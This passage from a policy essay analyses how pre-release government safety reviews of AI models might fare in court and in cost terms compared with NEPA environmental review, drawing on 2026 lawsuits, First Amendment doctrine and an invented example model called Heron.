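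In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025), a law professor, argued that people who fear AI catastrophes should accept narrow bills when legislators offer them. He was answering critics of California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, including Kevin Frazier, who wrote the warning about NEPA in Notice & Comment. The critics complained of vague terms and overstretched enforcers. Salib replied that these complaints apply to almost any law, and that whatever Congress eventually produced would probably be worse.

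Salib also pointed out that both bills covered only companies that spend more than $100 million on training, let those companies choose their own safeguards, and barred private lawsuits. The bar on lawsuits matters most for the comparison with NEPA, because it would stop neighbours and campaigners from using the courts to delay a release. Salib was wrong to expect no federal action on AI safety for years, since the administration restricted two models about a year later. But the administration acted without a statute or published rules, which makes a narrow bill look better.

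### Who could sue over a review

Someone who challenges a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act usually has to show that the decision is final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow. The plaintiff must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the decision caused and that a court could remedy.

Environmental plaintiffs can often meet these conditions. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court gave the example of someone living beside a proposed dam site, who can sue over a missing impact statement without proving that it would change the decision.

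People who live near a proposed project can often sue over its environmental review, but an AI model has no equivalent group of neighbors. A person who fears that Heron will help terrorists make a pathogen shares that fear with everyone else and can only guess what a stranger will do. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs' claimed injury depended on a similar chain of guesses. A parent whose child already confides in Heron would have a stronger basis for suing. Adding child safety to a review could therefore allow lawsuits by people who would be unable to sue over a review limited to catastrophes.

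The parent would still have trouble if the review only produced advice, because Heron's maker wouldn't need the government's clearance and cancelling the review would not take the model off the market. If a statute required approval before release, however, a judge could stop the release by cancelling the approval, and opponents would have the power that made NEPA lawsuits so effective.

Developers would sue for the opposite reason, to get a model released. A company whose product the government has blocked can easily prove an injury. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal challenges that AI restrictions might face, Mark and Scher (2025) highlight a 1983 ruling on car safety. It allows a court to overturn an agency's rule if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. A closed list of harms would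 help a developer argue that the agency had considered extra factors, while a broad description of harm would help an outside group argue that it had missed some.

Customers can sue as well. On 23 June 2026, Legion LegalTech, a California company whose Canadian programmers had lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5, asked a federal court to cancel the Commerce Department's order, according to Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model. Export control law exempts most decisions from ordinary judicial review, so plaintiffs need a narrower argument. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic, which had much more at stake, did not join the suit.

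Anthropic did sue the government in a different dispute, over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. It sued in March 2026, and a federal judge in San Francisco paused the government's ban on its products within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The judge ruled for the company in August. But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A developer can therefore get temporary relief far sooner than the 19 months a typical NEPA project spent in court, but it can't count on winning.

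### Free speech and the scope of a review

The August ruling found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech. Developers could also use the First Amendment against a review itself. Mark and Scher, who both work at AI safety organisations and favour restrictions, think the amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that a person produces with a model, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine.

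If courts agree, they may treat a licence to release a model as a "prior restraint", meaning a limit on speech before it takes place. Mark and Scher expect such a licence to survive if the law provides four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal.

A review's chances in court would depend partly on which harms it covers. Judges apply their strictest test to rules that target particular content, which requires the government to prove that the rule is narrowly drawn and serves a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think that preventing biological weapons would count as a compelling interest, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups even when the help was training in peaceful negotiation. They warn that some courts may find loss of control too abstract. A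 test of political neutrality would be much harder to defend, since officials would have to judge the opinions a model expresses.

This pressure has already affected Colorado's AI law. The state substantially narrowed the law in May 2026 after federal litigation, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. xAI had argued that the law's rules on discrimination would force changes to what Grok says. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) points out that laws that only make companies publish information about their models can face challenges too. Free-speech suits by AI developers would push a review to cover less, whereas lawsuits under NEPA mostly pushed agencies to study more.

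### Voluntary, classified and statutory reviews

A voluntary review gives a court little to examine. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House later said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. If a judge accepted that account, there would be no final decision to challenge.

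The government would still face some legal risk. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies, even informally, into suppressing speech. A developer that officials had pressed to change a model's political answers could rely on that ruling, but it would have to be willing to challenge the officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

Classifying the threshold makes an outside lawsuit even less likely, because outsiders can't show that officials misapplied a threshold they can't see. Officials therefore have little reason to pad their reports to satisfy a judge.

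A statute that barred outsiders from suing could still make the process slow. An agency setting binding test criteria normally must send its draft to the White House for up to 90 days, take public comments for 30 to 60 days, and send the final version back for up to another 90. Those steps can take eight months, not counting the time to write the rule, and a developer may update a model several times in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from White House review and public comment. The exemption would help testers keep up with new models, but it would also let officials add a goal before outsiders could object.

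### What a delay costs

Dean Ball's argument that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months applies to any hold on a release, but selective access raises a further problem. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball adds that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell worldwide, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred customers chosen by the government.

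Delays also hurt customers. Legion argued that a company can't regain the competitive ground it loses during a suspension, according to 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026). The June restrictions were meant to prevent cyberattacks, but they may have made some easier because they also cut off people who defend computer systems in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted.

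Suppose Heron would earn $200 million a week for 16 weeks, until a rival matches it, and then $40 million a week for another 20 weeks before its maker retires it, for a total of $4 billion. If a review delays only Heron by four weeks, its maker loses four weeks at the higher rate, worth $800 million, or 20% of the total. If the review also delays the rival by four weeks, Heron still has 16 weeks in the lead and loses four weeks at the lower rate, worth $160 million. A highway can wait much longer and lose a similar or smaller share of its value. If future benefits lose 3% of their value for each year of waiting, a three-year delay reduces the highway's value by about 8.5%.

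The review could also prevent a disaster. Suppose Heron may have a dangerous ability that its maker missed, and that four weeks of testing would find it half the time. If Heron runs only on its maker's servers, the company can switch it off once the harm begins, which limits the damage to $20 billion. If the company has published Heron's weights, nobody can recall the copies and the damage reaches $400 billion. The review prevents more expected harm than Heron's maker loses if the chance that the ability exists is above these levels:

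| How people get Heron | Damage if testers miss the ability | Break-even chance if only Heron waits | Break-even chance if the rival waits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the company's servers | $20 billion | 8% | 1.6% |
| As published weights | $400 billion | 0.4% | 0.08% |

These invented figures count only Heron's lost earnings. A full calculation would add the losses of customers and of the delayed rival, and subtract any sales that moved to another company, but the gap between the two rows would remain. An office with limited time should first review models whose developers plan to publish the weights, but the American order of June 2026 doesn't require those developers to take part.

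Anthropic switched Fable 5 off worldwide within about a day, which it could not have done if the public had been able to download the model. The government faced a similar problem in 1979, after it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Mark and Scher recount that the government dropped the case when a newspaper printed the information.

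The cost of an extra goal depends on when its tests take place. If a test for hiring bias takes two weeks after the other tests end, and only Heron is delayed, it costs another $400 million. If different staff run it during the original four weeks, it costs little more than their pay.

Developers also have powerful allies who want short reviews. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, warned publicly that restricting access to American models would undermine the president's own strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). NEPA studies grew for decades before Congress set page limits and deadlines, but AI companies are unlikely to wait that long to demand similar limits.

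### One site and a general-purpose model

An environmental impact statement usually describes one project in one place, so staff can map the wetlands and count the owls, but they can still miss something important. Builders started a dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967, and a biologist didn't discover the snail darter, a rare fish, there until 1973. The builders finished the dam in 1979. Faster, Please!'s *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI* blames NEPA for the delay, though the best-known halt to the project came under the Endangered Species Act.

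Reviewers of a general-purpose model don't know where or how people will use it. Fortune (2026) reported that government lawyers defending the Pentagon against Anthropic said AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them. Their description is fair if the aim is to find everything a model could do, though they had a case to win and CAISI does evaluate models for particular dangers.

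If a statute required the office to study "all significant effects" of Heron, then 50 kinds of use, 20 kinds of harm and 10 languages would give it 10,000 combinations to consider. Even if testers covered 99% of them, an opponent could still point to 100 omissions. AI testers have one advantage over environmental reviewers: they can run the real model thousands of times before its release, while reviewers can't build a trial dam. Repeated runs make it easier to answer a specific question about a model, but they don't help testers decide when they have asked enough questions.

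In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court let the railway board leave the effects of oil wells and refineries out of its review because they were separate from the railway in time and place. The same limit would leave an AI review with almost nothing to study, because nearly all of a model's harms happen later, somewhere else, and through another person's decision. A terrorist's use of Heron to make a pathogen is at least as remote from its release as the refinery was from the railway. An AI law therefore has to limit the review's scope by naming the harms to study.

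Naming them also makes it easier to see which harms need a different kind of review. LawAI, a legal research group, observed in comments on a California report that policies on discrimination and on cyberattacks involve different systems, companies and trade-offs. ICLE's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* warns that any risk can justify sweeping oversight when policymakers treat AI as a single thing.

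### Which parts of the comparison hold

| Feature of environmental review | Does it apply to AI review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Groups try to add their own goals to a popular law | Yes | Senators already link catastrophe to jobs and civil liberties |
| A duty to study every significant effect has no natural end | Yes, more strongly | A model has far more possible uses than a road or a dam |
| Some decisions are impossible to reverse | Yes, for published weights | A company can switch off a model on its own servers |
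| Neighbours have an obvious right to sue | No | Few people can show that a release will injure them in particular |
| Sponsors can often absorb a long wait | No | A model may lose its lead within months |
| Courts can exclude distant effects | No | Most harms from a model, including catastrophes, are distant effects |
| Outsiders can stop a project in court | Depends on the law | They need a binding approval to challenge and a right to challenge it |
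| Agencies pad their studies to survive lawsuits | Depends on the law | They have less reason to do so if the law names the harms and limits who can sue |
| The public can see a review growing | Depends on the law | Officials can expand a classified review without telling anyone |
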